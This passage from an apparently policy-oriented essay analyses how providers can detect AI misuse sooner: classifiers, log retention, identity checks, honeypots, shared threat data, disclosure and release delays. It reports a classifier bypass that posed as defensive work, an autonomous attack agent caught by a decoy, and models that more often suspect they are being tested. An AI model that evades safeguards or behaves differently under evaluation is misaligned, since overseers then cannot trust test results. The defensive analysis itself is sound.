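Any warning would then have to come from the plans, grant applications and questions about failed experiments of the people doing the dangerous work. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are of this kind. They came early and Anthropic saw them, but nobody can say whether they were precursors to catastrophic misuse because the scientists' intent is unclear.

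## Ways to shorten the delay or buy time

People can change most of the delays described so far. Providers decide how long to keep records and how closely to check their customers, and governments decide who must tell whom about a dangerous capability. Developers can also hold a model back to give others more time to prepare.

### Blocking requests as they arrive

A classifier that blocks a dangerous request acts within seconds and lengthens the onset delay by making that attempt fail. It can also shorten the noticing delay if a person follows up, as Anthropic did with the chikungunya grant application.

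Blocking also stops people with good reasons to ask. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August because they had caught too much harmless work, but kept virology and toxicology off limits. Anthropic loosened its safeguards again in November, when Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests and about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If Fable 5.1 was as strict as Fable 5 had been after the August change, about 9 percent of the original biology blocks remained in Fable 5.2.

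Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as the earlier ones. If so, most of the blocks Anthropic removed had stopped only harmless requests.

Attackers can try again after a block. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the bypass that led the US government to suspend Fable 5 in June, and it succeeds in over 99 percent of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a provider that records blocked requests can easily notice a hundred from one customer.

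The bypass used requests that looked like ordinary defensive work. Anthropic blocked the technique, and Fable can still write code, so thezvi's prediction in *AI #173* that no filter could fix this was too strong. thezvi argued that a model that can repair insecure code must be able to find the weakness an attacker would use, and the two abilities do overlap. Blocking one technique is also little evidence that the classifier would stop the next one.

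### Keeping records long enough to see a pattern

A provider can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests, so Anthropic began keeping all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples of what the records could reveal. The rule mainly affected organisations with agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing, since it already kept ordinary consumers' conversations.

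Nobody knows how many days sooner people would notice misuse with a 30-day record. The record would cover the two weeks between the first confirmed attack of the 2025 espionage campaign and its detection. Anthropic can keep requests longer if a classifier flags them, but otherwise the record would not cover a project that sends one suspicious request every six weeks.

The main objection is privacy. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them when, for example, an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each time they look. Many banks, law firms and healthcare companies still found the rule hard to accept because they have their own legal duties about who may see their data.

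Anthropic's answer, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, lets these customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software still searches the records for signs of misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic does not charge for this, though customers pay their cloud company for storage. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

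This arrangement works well against stolen access keys, because the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to act, but less well against misuse by the customer's own employees. If only customers see the warnings, it may also take longer for anyone to connect attacks on several of them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no stored records, so Anthropic gave up some of its ability to notice misuse in the meantime.

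### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks mainly shorten the attribution delay. They can also make bans more effective, which matters because some banned users return within days. Suppose an operator works until the provider notices, is shut out for a while, and then starts again:

$$\text{share of time active} = \frac{\text{noticing delay}}{\text{noticing delay} + \text{time to return}}$$

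If the provider takes 27 days to notice misuse and the operator needs 3 days to return after a ban, the operator is active 90 percent of the time. If identity checks lengthen the return to 27 days, this falls to 50 percent. The provider could get the same result without identity checks by noticing within 3 days. Bans are therefore a weak measure unless the provider notices misuse quickly.

Identity checks do little against stolen access, because the person who passed the check is the rightful customer. Anthropic describes a group that sold supposedly cheap access to Claude, secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model, and stole the buyers' Claude credentials to resell. The criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies also ran software that got through automated identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces. Stricter checks would stop more such criminals but also shut out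 honest users who lack the right documents or need to stay anonymous.

### Setting decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a computer that looks worth attacking and records what attackers do to it. The security company Symantec set one up to look like an AI model left open to the internet. In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack tool found it and sent it their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

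According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, Symantec learned that the model was supposed to find targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. A day later, a request from another address contained a script for downloading the mining software. The decoy recorded the script but did not run it.

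Symantec could see that a model was meant to direct the attack, which investigators often cannot tell from a victim's machines. It also did not have to wait for a victim to notice anything. But Symantec did not learn from the decoy who the operators were or how long they had been using the tool, so the time saved is unknown.

Decoys are cheap and expose no customer's private data. They can also catch people who hijack models running on other companies' computers, where no provider is watching. They won't catch a careful group that runs its own model and chooses its targets. Most of the 127,000 requests that Symantec's decoy logged came from people or programs looking for models to exploit or trying out stolen keys, so the total doesn't measure successful attacks.

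### Pooling what different companies know

Suppose three providers each investigate an account after 30 suspicious requests, and an attacker sends 20 to each provider, so none of them investigates. If they pooled their data and could tell that the accounts belonged to the same attacker, they would see 60 requests, which is enough to prompt an investigation.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange that would work in the public interest, collecting warning signs from model providers, cloud companies and others that run the infrastructure AI agents use. It would be modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, through which companies share signs of online fraud. Google already does something similar internally by comparing Gemini's logs with malware from real attacks.

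An exchange could shorten the time it takes to notice misuse and attribute it, and it might be the only way to notice misuse spread thinly across providers. It would depend on companies sharing information that could embarrass them or help their competitors. Police reports would not be enough, because only 15 percent of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement, according to a US Justice Department finding cited in the essay. Pooling customer data also makes the privacy problem worse, though providers could share account identifiers and attackers' network addresses without sharing conversations.

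### Telling defenders before the public

A warning can come before any misuse. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for reporting dangerous abilities as soon as someone finds them. They borrowed the idea from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and give it time to release a fix.

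In their system, a developer or independent researcher would send the evidence to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies able to respond. This is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out. If a developer discovers the ability in its own tests, defenders could hear about it before anyone has misused the model. The public, however, might find out later than it otherwise would.

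O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a developer that finds, before release, that its model is very good at hacking. In their example, the government and AI companies then use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, although it chose the participants itself.

Parts of the wider system now exist. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release, and state and European rules require reports of some serious incidents. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. But President Trump revoked the order behind the 2023 federal reporting rule, which O'Brien and colleagues had wanted to strengthen. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, which would create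 federal rules for reporting incidents and the risks of models that companies use internally. Together, these measures do not create a central office that sends reports of dangerous capabilities to defenders.

O'Brien and colleagues also recommended an agreed way of judging how serious a report is. Fable 5 was suspended for 18 days after Amazon's report, but thezvi argues that older models could easily find the same weaknesses in code. If that is right, an agreed way of judging the report might have spared customers the suspension.

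Such a system could also overwhelm its coordinator with trivial reports. Experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, and companies that fear punishment for failing to report may report everything.

### Letting defenders and trusted users go first

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. The public got Fable 5 on 9 June, six to ten weeks later. The gap lengthened the onset delay for everyone outside the programme and let defenders start responding before the public release.

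The head start seems to help, but only for a while. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in Mozilla's searches. Repairing everything one model can find therefore leaves flaws for the next one to find, so defenders need another head start with each new model.

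A developer that delays a release loses sales and some of its lead over competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of Anthropic, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

Trusted-user programmes continue the same idea after release. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through two Anthropic programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. These are the company's main way of helping researchers hindered by Fable's classifiers. They also make misuse quicker to attribute, because the provider knows who the users are. But it is easier to verify that someone is a virologist than to establish what they intend. Anthropic also reports that some criminals try to reach restricted models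 through these programmes.

Governments may also get access to models before the public. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A month is enough for officials to test a model and warn the operators of important systems, but probably not for those operators to replace vulnerable equipment.

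### The 60-to-90-day wait

In November 2026 Amodei proposed requiring companies that train a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

The wait is mainly meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development beyond human control. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the time would also allow more safety testing and better security. The wait restricts the company's internal use of the model but would not by itself stop the company from selling the model to customers, so it need not change the onset delay for that model.

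A waiting period would give people more time to prepare for later models, but perhaps not much more. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The effect was small because companies could continue research with their previous model, which was only slightly worse. Four months is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped a slower pace might bring, although the result depends on one uncertain forecast.

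Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which delayed superintelligence by 37 days in the same forecast. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check whether the company keeps to it. That is a good reason to place outside evaluators in the company, as Amodei also proposes.

Anthropic's other recent pause has more to do with misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models, and the critical essay says that it is holding some of them back until it has better misuse classifiers. This pause directly lengthens the onset delay for as long as it lasts.

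### What could come to light during a wait

These waits were all meant for other purposes, and they are short for giving misuse time to surface. The table assumes that some customers can use a model throughout the wait and that one of them misuses it on the first day. It shows the chance that the public knows about the misuse by the end of the wait, using the six-month exponential delay assumed earlier, and the chance that the provider knows by then if it takes one month on average to notice.

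| Length of the wait | Chance that the public knows by the end | Chance that the provider knows by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 37% |
| 30 days | 15% | 63% |
| 60 days | 28% | 86% |
| 90 days | 39% | 95% |

If the misuse could happen on any day of the wait, the chance that the public learns of it before the wait ends falls to about 15 percent for a 60-day wait and 21 percent for a 90-day wait. The wait would have to last nearly 14 months for 90 percent of misuses that happen on the first day to become public before it ends.

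Extending a wait from 60 to 90 days raises the public's chance of knowing about a dangerous use by only 11 percentage points. Relying on a provider that notices within a month, instead of waiting for publication, raises the chance by 58 points without lengthening the wait. Defenders can therefore learn much more during a short wait if the provider keeps good records and tells them promptly.

Waiting before a wider release reveals misuse only if some of the early users might misuse the model. Nobody will learn what criminals do with it while only government testers or carefully chosen companies have access. A developer could admit users in stages, keeping full records and pausing before each larger group, but some misuse might do harm during the early stages.

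### Sending attackers elsewhere

Strict safeguards may send attackers to another model. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security expert Rescorla (2026) calls the safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and argues that sophisticated users can switch to open models that are already good enough for many purposes. Rescorla concludes that policy should focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

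Having to switch models still sets an attacker back. The bird flu researcher who turned to two of Anthropic's weaker models got limited and mostly clerical help, and Zhipu's employees had to settle for older or less restricted models. As long as the best open-weight models are months behind, attackers who switch to one also lose some capability. The setback is smaller for attacks that don't need the best model, and it will shrink as open-weight models catch up.

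The loss of visibility may matter more. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that attackers will leave hosted models if safeguards become too restrictive, and providers will no longer see what they do. A provider that blocked less and monitored more would learn more about its attackers, but it would also help some of them. That could be sensible for clumsy fraud, where each case does little harm, but it would be reckless for help with a pandemic virus, because a single success could outweigh everything the provider learned.

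Rescorla is right to emphasize damage for harms that people can limit afterwards. But classifiers are still useful alongside protections such as better software, because delaying an attacker by a few months gives others time to put those protections in place.

### Testing before release

Testing a model before release avoids these delays, because testers can discover an ability before any outsider has used it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Testers don't have to wait for a break-in to learn that the newer model is better at finding flaws.

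Tests mostly find the risks that someone thought to look for. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their policies focus on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. The scores measure what companies promise, so some may do more in practice.

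Large numbers of users will find things that testers miss. Suppose one conversation in a million reveals a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for. Ten thousand test conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of revealing it. If customers have ten million conversations a day, about ten will reveal it daily, though the provider still has to recognise the ability when it appears.

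Test results may also become harder to trust as models improve. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not show who wants to use them for harm.

Testing before release and monitoring after it therefore work best in sequence. Developers can use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs at release, when there is no misuse to observe. Monitoring can then show how people get around those safeguards and what the testers missed, and developers can add each discovery to the tests they run before releasing the next model.
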